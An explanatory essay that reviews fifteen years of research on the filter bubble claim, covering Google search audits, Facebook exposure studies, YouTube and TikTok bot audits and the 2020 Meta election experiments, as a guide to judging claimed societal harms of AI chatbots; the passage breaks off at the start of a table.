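# What the filter bubble controversy teaches about evaluating claimed societal harms of AI

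## What the filter bubble claim said and why it was believed

A person is in a filter bubble when personalising algorithms show them mostly what fits their existing views, without their having chosen this. Eli Pariser, an American activist who had run the campaign group MoveOn.org, popularised the term in 2011. He warned that search engines and social networks were confining each person to their own set of information, and that this would harm democracy. After Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump in 2016, the idea became a standard explanation for political division. Researchers have tested it for about fifteen years, and the results are more mixed than its popularity suggests.

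People now make claims similar in form about AI chatbots, saying that they manipulate opinions, foster emotional dependence, and weaken knowledge and thinking. Chatbots are also commercial systems that adapt to their users in ways the users cannot see, and critics again infer harm to society from a plausible mechanism and some striking cases. The filter bubble claim is older, and there are far more measurements to test it against.

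### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

Personalised news was first presented as a benefit to readers. In his 1995 book *Being Digital*, Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a newspaper called the Daily Me that would mix the headlines with stories about the reader's acquaintances and the places the reader was about to visit. In the same passage, which is in Elon University's database of early predictions about the internet, he also described a "Daily Us" for Sunday afternoons, when people like to come across things they never knew would interest them. Readers would use a knob to turn personalisation up or down and a slider to move coverage of public affairs from left to right.

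The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) argued in *Democracy and the Internet* that a diverse society needs people to encounter material they did not choose in advance and to have some experiences in common. Newspapers and the evening news had supplied both, more or less by accident. He also feared group polarization, the tendency of people who lean one way to lean further that way after talking among themselves.

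Sunstein's 2007 essay *Sunstein on the Internet and Political Polarization* describes a Colorado experiment. Researchers put about 60 people into groups of five or six, either liberals from Boulder or conservatives from Colorado Springs, and had each group discuss civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty for 15 minutes. In almost every case, people's anonymous answers were more extreme afterwards, and the members of each group disagreed less with one another. Sunstein suggested that this happens because people in such groups hear mostly one side's arguments, want the others to think well of them, and become more confident when others agree with them. The experiment is decent evidence about conversation, but he mentions no mixed groups for comparison, and scrolling alone through links is rather different from talking in a group.

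Sunstein had already noticed that companies could build a Daily Me for a reader by working out what similar people liked, but he worried mainly about people sorting themselves. Pariser, in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), focused on the algorithm. He dated the change to 4 December 2009, when Google began to personalise results for everyone, even people who had not logged in, using 57 "signals" such as location, browser and past searches. He argued that the bubble was new in three ways: each person is alone in it, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers; it is invisible; and nobody chooses to enter it, whereas a person who turns on Fox News knows roughly what to expect.

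Pariser's claim differs from Sunstein's in that readers do not choose the filtering. This moved the blame from the reader to the company and suggested changing the code as a remedy. Pariser asked for that change directly in his March 2011 TED talk, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, with people from Google and Facebook in the audience.

### How a search engine or a feed personalises

Personalisation largely means guessing what someone will click. In Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011), the engineer Amit Singhal gave the example of an apple farmer who often visits sites about apple varieties and so becomes more likely to get results about the fruit than about the computers. For people who had not signed in, Google used up to 180 days of past searches, linked to the browser by a cookie. Singhal added that Google was not confident enough to guess that a person wanted the New York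 Times rather than the Wall Street Journal, and that some of its algorithms deliberately promoted variety. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but his list of other things that alter results (language, location, and what the person typed just before) is still useful.

A company has more freedom to choose what appears in a social media feed than in search results, because no search term constrains it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that almost every platform ranks posts by how likely the user is to "engage" with them, meaning to like, comment, share or keep watching. In 2010 Facebook did this with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers had set by hand. EdgeRank scored a post higher if the user had recently interacted with the person who posted it, higher again if it was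 an engaging type of post such as a photo, and lower as it aged.

Machine learning has since replaced most such formulas. The software looks through records of behaviour for an answer to one question: how did people similar to this user respond to posts similar to this one? X (2026), in the code it published for its "For You" feed, predicts the probability of fifteen different actions for each post and combines them:

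score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, reposts and shares raise a post's score, and blocks, mutes and reports lower it. With invented weights of 1 for a like and 10 for a repost, a post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a repost would score 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, with adjustments such as a penalty for too many posts by one author.

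The formula doesn't refer to politics, but it could still produce a political slant if people mostly click on links from their own side. Narayanan describes something comparable at Netflix, where users complained that the company matched film thumbnails to their race, although it had never asked for their race. Viewing histories can be enough to produce that pattern. But people also comment on posts that infuriate them, so the same ranking could promote the other side's content instead. The predictions are also weak for any one person. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The mechanism therefore makes a filter bubble possible, but knowing how it works isn't enough to determine how strong its effect is, or even which side's content it favors.

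### What Pariser's examples could show

Pariser relied on three stories. In the spring of 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, he asked two friends to search Google for "BP". One got investment information and the other got news, and the number of results also differed, at about 180 million and 139 million. In early 2011 he asked several friends to search for "Egypt", and he showed his TED audience two of the screenshots. Scott's page was full of results about the protests there, while Daniel's first page did not mention them. The third story was about Pariser's own Facebook feed. He leaned left but had made an effort to befriend conservatives on the site, and one day he noticed that their links had disappeared from his feed.

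The screenshots show that two people could type the same word into Google and get different results, which many users at the time did not know. They show little about how often this happened, because Pariser picked the pairs, or why it happened, because location or an earlier search could explain the difference.

Another problem with the BP story is that it fits just as well with a search engine whose results vary for reasons that have little to do with users' opinions. Pariser described both friends as educated, white, left-leaning women from the Northeast, and he reasoned that if two such similar people saw such different pages, an elderly Republican in Texas would see something even more different. But the two friends were on the same political side, so a political difference can't explain why their pages differed.

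The Facebook story comes closest to the claim. Pariser clicked less on his conservative friends' links, so EdgeRank could plausibly have ranked their posts lower, and most people never reach the bottom of a feed. Narayanan cites Instagram's report that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. Still, this was an inference about one account. Pariser wrote in the book that Facebook was "apparently" counting his clicks, but on stage he stated this as fact.

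Readers who tried to check the claim themselves had nobody else's results to compare with their own. In Time's *Bursting the Bubble* (2011), a reviewer with progressive views searched for Barack Obama and found favourable pages, then searched for the Republican John Boehner and found some very hostile ones, but he could not tell whether a conservative would have seen the reverse. A few writers, among them Jacob Weisberg in Slate, were sceptical from the start. But if bubbles are invisible from inside, as Pariser held, personal experience can neither confirm nor refute the claim, and testing it requires comparing many people's results.

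### Filter bubble, echo chamber, selective exposure

Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose content that agrees with them. An echo chamber is a group whose members hear mostly one another's views, whether through choice, social ties or algorithms. A conservative who reads only conservative newspapers is an example of selective exposure, which can happen without the internet. If she joins an online group where like-minded people post for each other, she is in an echo chamber. She is in a filter bubble only to the extent that a ranking system hides opposing posts she would otherwise have seen. Changing the ranking would help with the filter bubble but might not change which newspapers she reads.

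People confused these ideas from the beginning. When Pariser went on Democracy Now! in May 2011, the programme introduced his book by saying that the internet was becoming an echo chamber. Barack Obama, in his farewell speech as president, warned of people who "retreat into our own bubbles", which implies that people choose their bubbles. The media scholar Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, complains that neither Pariser nor Sunstein defined his term clearly, so researchers had to make up their own definitions, and one team could find bubbles where another found none because they had looked for different things. Bruns's own definition of a filter bubble, a group that chooses to communicate mostly within itself, illustrates the problem because it doesn't mention algorithms.

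### From a talk to common belief

The claim had an audience before 2016, and that year's votes gave it a much larger one. NPR (2016) featured Pariser's talk in an episode on reconciliation that December, a few weeks after the American election, and stated as fact in the programme's summary that filter bubbles are bad for democracy. Bruns writes that by 2019 people saw filter bubbles as critical enablers of Brexit, of Trump and of Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil. The claim's focus had also shifted from search results, as in Pariser's book, to social media.

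Teachers and researchers treated the claim as settled. Cabrillo College's course page *Online "Filter Bubbles"* pairs Pariser's talk with a passage by the investor Roger McNamee, who writes that each person sees an internet tailored to suggest that everyone else agrees with them. *"Down the Rabbit Hole" of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube*, a 2021 article, states in passing that empirical studies have shown that echo chambers and filter bubbles deepen ideological division, citing a single reference.

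The claim was easy to believe because the companies said openly that they personalised content, they had a financial reason to maximise clicks, and almost anyone could recognise the description in their own feed.

Pariser later became less sure of parts of the claim. In The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), he told the journalist Julia Angwin that he had put too much weight on content and too little on relationships. He now thought it "a bit of a naive or a simplistic view" that a liberal who saw more of Fox News would grow more sympathetic to conservatives. In practice, he said, the liberal sees the most inflammatory clip and thinks worse of everyone who watches the channel. He still judged the overall situation about as bad as he had expected. Angwin's team had just released a tool that showed the Facebook feeds of Trump and Biden voters side by side, using a panel of more than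 2,500 people, and the political news in them differed starkly. Pariser pointed out that the tool selected whatever differed most. The comparison also could not separate the effect of Facebook's ranking from the effect of the pages each group chose to follow, which presumably differed already.

### Four claims in one

The filter bubble claim is a chain of four steps, each of which needs its own kind of evidence, but the public argument treated it as a single claim to believe or reject. Two pairs of terms help describe these steps. Like-minded content comes from sources that share the user's political side, and cross-cutting content comes from sources on the other side. A ranking system selects and orders the posts in an algorithmic feed, while a chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

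| Step | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Difference | Algorithms show people different things | People with opposed politics send the same query from the same place at the same moment and get nearly the same results |
| 2. Narrowing | This narrows what people see | Users meet as much cross-cutting content in an algorithmic feed as in a chronological one, or as much as they would pick for themselves |
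| 3. Attitudes | The narrowing changes people's attitudes | Researchers make some people's feeds more like-minded, at random, and their attitudes stay close to everyone else's |
| 4. Society | The changes add up to harm to society | Hostility between political camps grows as fast where people hardly use personalised feeds as where they use them heavily |

Pariser's screenshots are evidence for the first step only, and each step needs its own evidence. Feeds can differ a great deal without being narrow, as when one person gets more football and another more cookery. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site that resembled YouTube and controlled its recommendations to test their effect on attitudes. The experiment could not show whether YouTube really recommends videos in that way.

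If any step fails, so does this route to harm, though algorithms might still do damage in other ways, for example by rewarding politicians who post angrily. The step from attitudes to society is the hardest to test, because a shift too small to detect in a few thousand people might matter across a country, and there is no otherwise identical country without feeds to compare it with.

### What an experiment can rule out

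Most of the good evidence on attitudes comes from experiments, and understanding them takes a little statistics. In a hypothetical study of 2,000 people, researchers toss a coin for each person, so that about 1,000 get a feed with fewer like-minded posts and about 1,000 keep their usual one. Because this random assignment leaves who gets which feed entirely to chance, the two groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else. A later difference larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the feed.

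After three months, the researchers measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other. Participants rate both sides on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, and the gap between the two ratings is their score. If the average gap is 50 points in the usual feed and 49 in the new one, the effect is a reduction of 1 point. To compare this with studies that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. If the SD is 25 points, the effect is 1/25, or 0.04 SD.

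A different sample of 2,000 people would have produced a slightly different estimate. Researchers express that uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from a reduction of 3.2 points to an increase of 1.2 points. Because it includes zero, the researchers would report no statistically significant effect.

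Now suppose that another team runs the same study with only 40 people and also measures a 1-point reduction. Their interval runs from a reduction of about 17 points to an increase of about 15. The large study has ruled out a big change in either direction, while the small one has ruled out hardly anything, yet both teams report no significant effect and a headline writer would treat the two results as the same. The biologist Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns that many scientists still read a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. He recommends, among other remedies, the equivalence test, in which researchers name the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the data exclude effects that large. If 5 points is the smallest change that matters, only the study of 2,000 people passes.

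Suppose half of the people who got the new feed disliked it and switched back at once. Researchers usually still compare everyone they assigned to the new feed with everyone they did not, because the people who switch back may be the most partisan, and without them the two groups would no longer be alike. This comparison gives the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not the person received it. In the invented study, that is the 1-point reduction. If assignment did nothing to those who switched back, the effect on those who kept the new feed was twice as large, a 2-point reduction, and the interval doubles too, from a reduction of 6.4 points to an increase of 2.4. So even the study of 2,000 has not ruled out a 5-point change among people who actually used the new feed.

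## Records and audits of what people were actually shown

The first two steps of the filter bubble claim concern what appears on people's screens, so testing them depends more on good records than on random assignment. Pariser had screenshots from a few friends. Since 2012, researchers have collected search results, browsing histories and feeds from thousands of people, and in Facebook's case from millions. They have also run audits, in which they query a system from outside, often with automated accounts, and record what it shows. What people read depends both on what a platform offers them and on what they pick from it, and most arguments about these studies concern how to separate the two.

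### Google, 2012 to 2020

Pariser's stories about Google were the easiest to check. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2013 paper, describes tests from 2012 and 2013. The researchers paid 200 Americans with Google accounts to let their browsers run the same 80 searches. Whenever a participant's browser sent a query, two new accounts with almost no history simultaneously sent the same one.

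The study used two new accounts because Google's results also vary for reasons other than personalisation. The company updates its index, its data centres return slightly different results, and it tests changes on some users. The difference between two identical accounts measures this noise, and only differences beyond it count as personalisation. By that measure, Google personalised 11.7% of results, or roughly one result on a page of ten. On Bing, with 100 participants, the figure was 15.8%. The top results varied least on both search engines.

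To find out what changed Google's results, the team built accounts that differed in only one way and had each run 120 searches a day for a month. Pages requested from different states usually differed by one result, and being logged in slightly changed the order. Age, gender, past searches, past clicks and browsing history had no effect that the team could distinguish from noise. Some accounts searched for news 24 times a day and always clicked on the same outlet, such as Fox News. That should have been an unmistakable signal, but it made no measurable difference either.

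The tests also measured how much an earlier search could change the results, which is one possible explanation for the BP story. When two searches came less than ten minutes apart, the first influenced Google's results for the second. Someone who searched for Hawaii and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters got results about its Hawaiian shops. On average, only seven of the ten results stayed the same.

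A month of invented history provides much less data for personalisation than years of real use. The 200 participants had real histories, but their searches went over an unencrypted connection on which Google had switched off some kinds of personalisation. Hannák and colleagues call their figures a lower bound.

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by recording ordinary use. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved every page of Google results as it appeared on screen. The researchers also collected the results people clicked on and the other sites they visited. They obtained results pages from 276 people around the 2018 American election and from 459 in 2020. They scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. They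 then compared strong Republicans with strong Democrats.

| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites that Google showed them | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites they clicked on in the results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale Fox News and Breitbart are 0.134 apart, and the Washington Post and the New York Times are 0.026 apart. Google therefore showed both camps nearly the same mix of outlets. People widened the gap by what they clicked, and widened it further by the sites they visited without going through Google. Age and search terms largely explained the small gap in the results.

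This is strong evidence against a political filter bubble in Google Search, at least in those two years. *Search engine effects on news consumption*, a browsing study from 2022, adds to this evidence. It reports that news sites had more politically mixed audiences among visitors who came through Google than among those who came on their own.

### Browsing in 2013

Search and social media can make people's reading differ more from one another's while also making each person's reading more varied. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News Consumption* (Flaxman, Goel and Rao, 2016) found both effects in browsing records from March to May 2013, which came from an add-on for Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The analysis covers only about 50,000 of the 1.2 million American users, or 4%, who had read at least ten substantial news articles and two opinion pieces in the three months.

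Flaxman and colleagues scored each outlet by the estimated share of its readers who had voted Republican, which was 0.30 for the BBC and 0.59 for Fox News. A reader's own score, μ, is the typical score of the outlets that person reads. Segregation is then the typical distance between two readers picked at random:

segregation = √(average of (μ₁ − μ₂)²) = √2 × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of readers' scores. For news that people read by going directly to an outlet's site, σ was 0.076, so segregation was about 0.11, the distance between ABC News and Fox News. Segregation was only slightly higher, at 0.12, for news reached through social media or search. For opinion pieces, it was 0.13 for direct visits, 0.17 for social media and 0.20 for search. Yet people also read more articles from the opposing side when they arrived through search or social media than through direct visits.

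Social media can move two people's news reading further apart while showing each of them more opposing material. Suppose each person reads one newspaper's website every morning, one paper slightly left of centre and the other slightly right. The two are politically close in what they read, and neither reads the other side. Then both start following links on social media. One gets mostly left-wing articles with a few conservative ones, and the other gets the reverse. Whether this change counts as narrowing depends on whether one compares the readers with each other or with their own earlier reading.

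The larger finding was that neither channel mattered much. Only one in 300 clicks on Facebook links led to substantial news. Direct visits made up 79% of news reading, and 78% of these readers got most of their news from a single publication. Less than 5% of the partisan articles read by people away from the political centre came from the other side. So there was plenty of narrow reading in 2013, but most of it looks like selective exposure and habit.

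Those proportions have presumably changed since, and the records covered only desktop computers. Browsing records also include only the links people opened, not the ones they scrolled past, so Flaxman and colleagues could not tell whether the extra segregation on social media came from ranking, from friends or from clicking.

### Facebook in 2014

Facebook had the missing records of what users were shown. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), a study by Facebook employees, used data from July 2014 to January 2015 on 10.1 million American users who had stated their political leaning in their profiles. It classified 226,000 links to news and opinion by the politics of the people who shared them, then measured how much of this content was cross-cutting at successive stages.

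| Cross-cutting share of news links | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If links came from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Links that friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Links that appeared in the feed after ranking | about 22.5% | about 34% |
| Links the user clicked on | about 21% | about 30% |

The last two rows follow from the relative reductions that Bakshy and colleagues report. Ranking made cross-cutting links less likely to appear than like-minded ones, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. People were then less likely to click on the cross-cutting links they saw, by 6% for liberals and 17% for conservatives.

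Ranking had a small effect, which for liberals was tiny compared with the effect of having mostly liberal friends. Facebook (2015) emphasised in its announcement that people's feeds reflected the views of friends on both sides. The paper's main conclusion, that individual choice limits exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do, fits conservatives much better than liberals. For liberals, ranking reduced this exposure slightly more than their own clicking did, so the conclusion holds for them only if having like-minded friends counts as a choice.

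Critics objected to the sample within hours. In *The Facebook "It's Not Our Fault" Study* (2015), the communication scholar Christian Sandvig pointed out that only 9% of users stated a political affiliation and that the researchers could interpret fewer than half of those statements, which left about 4% of users in the sample. People who state their politics probably choose news differently, so a comparison between choice and ranking among them may not hold for other users. The researchers replied in *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015) that their 10.1 million people were 25% of active American adults on the site. The two percentages differ mainly because Sandvig counted all users and the researchers counted active ones. The researchers agreed that the sample had too many men and probably too many people with a strong interest in politics to represent the whole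 public. They also had preliminary signs that people with weaker affiliations encountered more cross-cutting content at every stage, which would make the ordinary user's feed broader than the table suggests.

Sandvig's other, more fundamental objection was to comparing the effect of users' clicks with the effect of the ranking. Users can click only on what the ranking shows them, and their clicks in turn affect the ranking. He likened the comparison to studying coal miners who smoke and concluding that smoking is less dangerous than mining.

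He is partly right. Researchers can measure how much cross-cutting content the ranking stage removes, and it removed little. But that measurement leaves out other effects of Facebook's software. The company also recommended friends, and a link at the top of the feed was 10 to 15% more likely to get a click than the same link in fortieth place. Messing himself accepted much of this criticism eight years later. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), he wrote that the claim about individual choice had ignored friend recommendations and dismissed the ways a site's design steers people.

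### Facebook in 2020

A much larger study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023), was not limited to self-declared partisans. It used aggregated data on 208 million American users to analyse political news around the 2020 election. It compared the news that could have appeared in people's feeds with what did appear, and then with what they clicked on, shared or reacted to. Its segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives all see the same things and 1 if they see nothing in common.

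Segregation was high and, by their main analysis, rose at each stage. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an almost entirely conservative audience, and no comparable part had an almost entirely liberal one. Of the political news pages that Meta's outside fact-checkers rated false, 97% had more conservative viewers than liberal ones. Lazer, one of the study's leaders, said in Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says* that pages and groups drove the segregation more than friends did. The 2014 study had left out pages and groups.

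Whether Facebook's ranking added to the segregation is less clear. Solomon Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a letter to *Science*, argued that the reported increase depended on scoring whole websites instead of individual links. YouTube, for example, hosts both far-left and far-right videos. If liberals click on one set and conservatives on the other, a single score for the site hides the split that scores for each video would show. When González-Bailón and colleagues scored individual links, they found much more segregation overall, but no meaningful difference before and after ranking.

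González-Bailón and Lazer replied that this average hid opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation for links from friends and pages but reduced it substantially for links from groups. They added that the uniformly conservative part of the audience grew after ranking, however they scored the content. Messing's argument about the overall average is stronger, but the reply is a good reason not to treat "the algorithm" as a single force. Neither side disputes that audiences were already strongly segregated before ranking. Facebook contributed to that segregation by recommending pages and groups to join. Audience measurements also don't show how much of any one person's feed was like-minded, but experiments from the same project recorded this.

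The difference between scoring websites and scoring links matters for older work too. Flaxman and colleagues and Robertson and colleagues both scored whole sites, so they would have missed a liberal and a conservative reading different columnists in the same newspaper, and the partisan gaps they reported are probably too small. The comparison between what people saw on Google and what they chose is less affected by this error, unless Google was showing liberals and conservatives different articles from the same outlet.

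### How automated accounts work, and why they can exaggerate

People worried that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to extreme videos. In 2019 the company changed its recommendation system, and claimed that the changes cut watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. Nobody outside YouTube can rebuild the earlier version, so studies that use later data can neither confirm nor refute claims about it.

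Much of the evidence comes from "sock puppets", which are browsers that software controls to imitate users. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) ran each puppet in isolation, so that YouTube treated it as a separate viewer. Each puppet first watched a series of videos with a particular political slant, which gave YouTube a viewing history to base recommendations on. The software then recorded the homepage recommendations, opened a starting video and kept following the "up next" recommendations, while the researchers tracked the slant of each video. YouTube is personalising by politics if puppets trained on left-wing and right-wing videos get different recommendations, and following the recommendations leads to more extreme videos if the slant grows along the trail.

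Audits of this kind have found politically slanted recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) accept this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, but argue that it does not show how much slanted viewing the recommender causes. Researchers may train a puppet on a higher share of extreme videos than any real person watches. The puppet also plays whatever is recommended next, whereas a person can ignore the list, search for something else or stop watching. And the audit does not show what a similar viewer would have watched without recommendations. If that viewer would have chosen equally partisan videos anyway, the recommender did not make their viewing more partisan.

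The results also depend on which part of the site researchers test. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023) describes one audit in which YouTube's recommended channels led towards extremists, and another in which its recommended videos led towards mainstream news. In an audit of conspiracy topics such as the moon landing, puppets that watched misinformation got more of it. When researchers repeated the audit later, recommendations about 9/11 conspiracies had become worse. *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media* (2024) cites an audit in which puppets escaped a misinformation bubble by watching videos that debunked the misinformation. Audits with puppets can show what kind of video a sequence of clicks leads to, but not how many people make those clicks.

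*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined survey answers with records of what 1,181 Americans watched in 2020, after YouTube changed its recommendations. Viewing of extremist channels, and of "alternative" channels that may lead to them, was heavily concentrated among a small group who already scored high on resentment towards women and racial minorities. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely followed them. Chen and colleagues found no sign that YouTube was sending ordinary viewers down rabbit holes in 2020, but YouTube was still hosting the videos and recommending them to subscribers.

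### Separating the viewer's taste from the recommender's push

Records like these don't show what the same viewers would have watched if they had let YouTube choose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues designed their "counterfactual bots" to find out. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. These included the histories of all the heaviest consumers of far-right videos they could find, along with those of some centrists for comparison.

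For each history, four logged-in bots watched the real person's first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. Then they parted. One bot carried on with the next 60 videos that the person had actually watched. Another always took the top "up next" suggestion, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage. The researchers subtracted one kind of viewing from the other:

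preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

As a hypothetical example, suppose the person's videos average 0.18 on a scale where positive means conservative, and the bot's average 0.10. The preference is 0.08, which means the person watched more partisan videos than YouTube would have supplied. A negative number for a conservative viewer would mean that YouTube was supplying videos further to the right than the person wanted.

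The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers and small for centrists. The videos also did not become steadily more extreme over the 60 steps, contrary to the rabbit-hole story. The pattern was the same for far-left viewers, and when the bots subscribed to the far-right viewers' favourite channels.

Another test used bots to check whether YouTube keeps recommending videos that match a person's old tastes after those tastes change. The bots watched far-right videos, then switched to videos from a centrist's viewing history. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of the new videos. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90, especially when the bot had a longer far-right history.

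This is the most convincing of the YouTube studies, because it compares like with like and starts from real people's viewing. However, the bots covered only desktop viewing, and the researchers compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Some of the moderation may also be dilution, since a video picked at random from a homepage can easily be a music video. A more basic problem is that the person's own history was never free of recommendations. YouTube had presumably suggested some of those 60 videos, and earlier suggestions may have helped form the taste the bots were copying. So the study shows that passively following YouTube in 2023 would have made heavy partisans' viewing more moderate, but not what they would have watched on a YouTube without recommendations.

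### TikTok and X in 2025 and 2026

TikTok relies on recommendations much more than Facebook did in 2014, since most of what people watch on TikTok comes from accounts they don't follow. *AutoLike* (2025), which presents a new auditing method, cites an analysis of real TikTok data in which the app personalised 30% to 50% of videos, and likes and follows had the strongest influence. This establishes the first step of the claim for TikTok, but not the second.

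Automated accounts can also make personalisation look weaker than it is. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts that posed as people in their early twenties. In a pilot, accounts passively watched large numbers of left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but this did not produce meaningful political personalisation. The researchers then changed the training so that the accounts actively searched for well-known partisan channels. Had they stopped at the pilot, they might have reported that TikTok barely responds to users' politics. The result depends heavily on how much researchers train the accounts, and no amount is obviously correct unless they copy real viewers, as Hosseinmardi and colleagues did.

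Some recent work has looked for a political lean across a whole platform. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports the lean described in its title. Such a lean could matter a great deal in an election, but it is a different problem from the one Pariser described, because it would show Democrats more of what they disagree with.

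All these findings may go out of date quickly. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2025 re-examination that found earlier TikTok audits reproduced poorly and stayed valid only briefly. On X, some of the best evidence about what feeds contain comes from real users who took part in experiments in 2023, and X has since rebuilt its ranking system.

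### The small group behind the average

If 990 out of 1,000 viewers see one extremist video a year and the other ten see 500 each, the average is about six, which describes nobody in the group. A company could cite that average as evidence that its platform is safe, and a critic could cite the ten heavy viewers as evidence that it isn't, without either misreporting the data.

Actual exposure is concentrated among a small share of people. In the Google study, about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of all visits to unreliable news sites, in both 2018 and 2020. Hosseinmardi and colleagues examined the histories of 4,583 frequent YouTube viewers and found heavy far-right viewing in only 90 of them. But YouTube has more than 250 million users in the United States, and even 1% of them would be over 2.5 million people.

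Small groups are also hard to study. A representative survey of 1,181 people, the size of Chen and colleagues' sample, would contain about 12 members of a group that makes up 1% of the population. That is too few to say much about how members differ from one another or how they came to be in the group. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately over-represented far-right viewers for this reason, but their most extreme category still contained only 17 histories. A study that finds no effect on the average user may have had almost no chance of detecting a large effect on such a small group.

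The concentration does not mean that algorithms created the group. Evidence from 2020 onwards suggests that most of these viewers went looking for the videos or had already subscribed to the channels. Chen and colleagues' heavy viewers scored high on resentment before the researchers recorded their viewing, so the videos they watched in 2020 are unlikely to be the original cause. Earlier viewing, perhaps on YouTube as it was before 2019, could still have contributed to that resentment, but we can't tell from 2020 viewing records whether it did.

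## Experiments that Meta ran with academics in 2020

Researchers can't tell from viewing records whether what people saw changed their opinions, so they needed randomised experiments. To alter Facebook's ranking for thousands of users during an election, they needed the company's help, because the ranking runs on its servers. In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to help. The experiments that followed are among the largest tests of the third step of the filter bubble claim, that narrowed feeds change attitudes.

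### Who controlled what

Professors Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. They picked 15 colleagues, and Meta could not veto their choices. The supplement to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues) describes how the two sides divided the work. The academics began proposing questions and designs in March 2020, and Meta could refuse a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta paid for recruitment, data collection and the participants' fees. The academics took no money for the project, although nine who worked on one of the experiments disclosed other past or present ties to Meta, such as grants, consulting fees or shares.

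Meta also held the data. Its staff extracted records from the platform and did much of the first analysis, while NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, questioned the participants. The academics checked the code, looked at some outputs through screen sharing and, where they could, reran the analyses on data without identifying details. They registered their analysis plans in advance and had final say over the text of each paper. Meta could review drafts, but could ask for changes only to protect confidential or personal information.

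The project also appointed an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who could attend meetings and read documents. He found the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other projects should copy the arrangement. Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* quotes his verdict that the arrangement was "independence by permission from Meta". *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Wagner also thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. In an interview with Tech Policy Press, he said that academics who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which gives them access to raw data. This team refused to do so because it expected intense scrutiny. Refusing Meta's money protected the academics from one conflict of interest but left them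 more dependent on what Meta chose to show them.

These safeguards make it unlikely that Meta tampered with the published results, but they were less effective where the academics did not know what to ask for.

### What changed on people's screens

Three of the experiments altered feeds from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Meta placed invitations to take part at the top of people's feeds. According to Iyer, 193,880 people responded on Facebook, or 1.3% of the 14.6 million who saw the invitation. The researchers then divided volunteers among the project's experiments.

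Andrew Guess of Princeton, with Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford, led two of the three experiments. One replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one on both Facebook and Instagram. The other removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran the third, with 23,377 Facebook users (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). For half of them, Facebook pushed down all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, political or not, as strongly as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty.

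The reports on all three give the same figures for people with the usual feed, so the experiments apparently shared one comparison group.

| Facebook feed | Like-minded content | Cross-cutting content |
|---|---|---|
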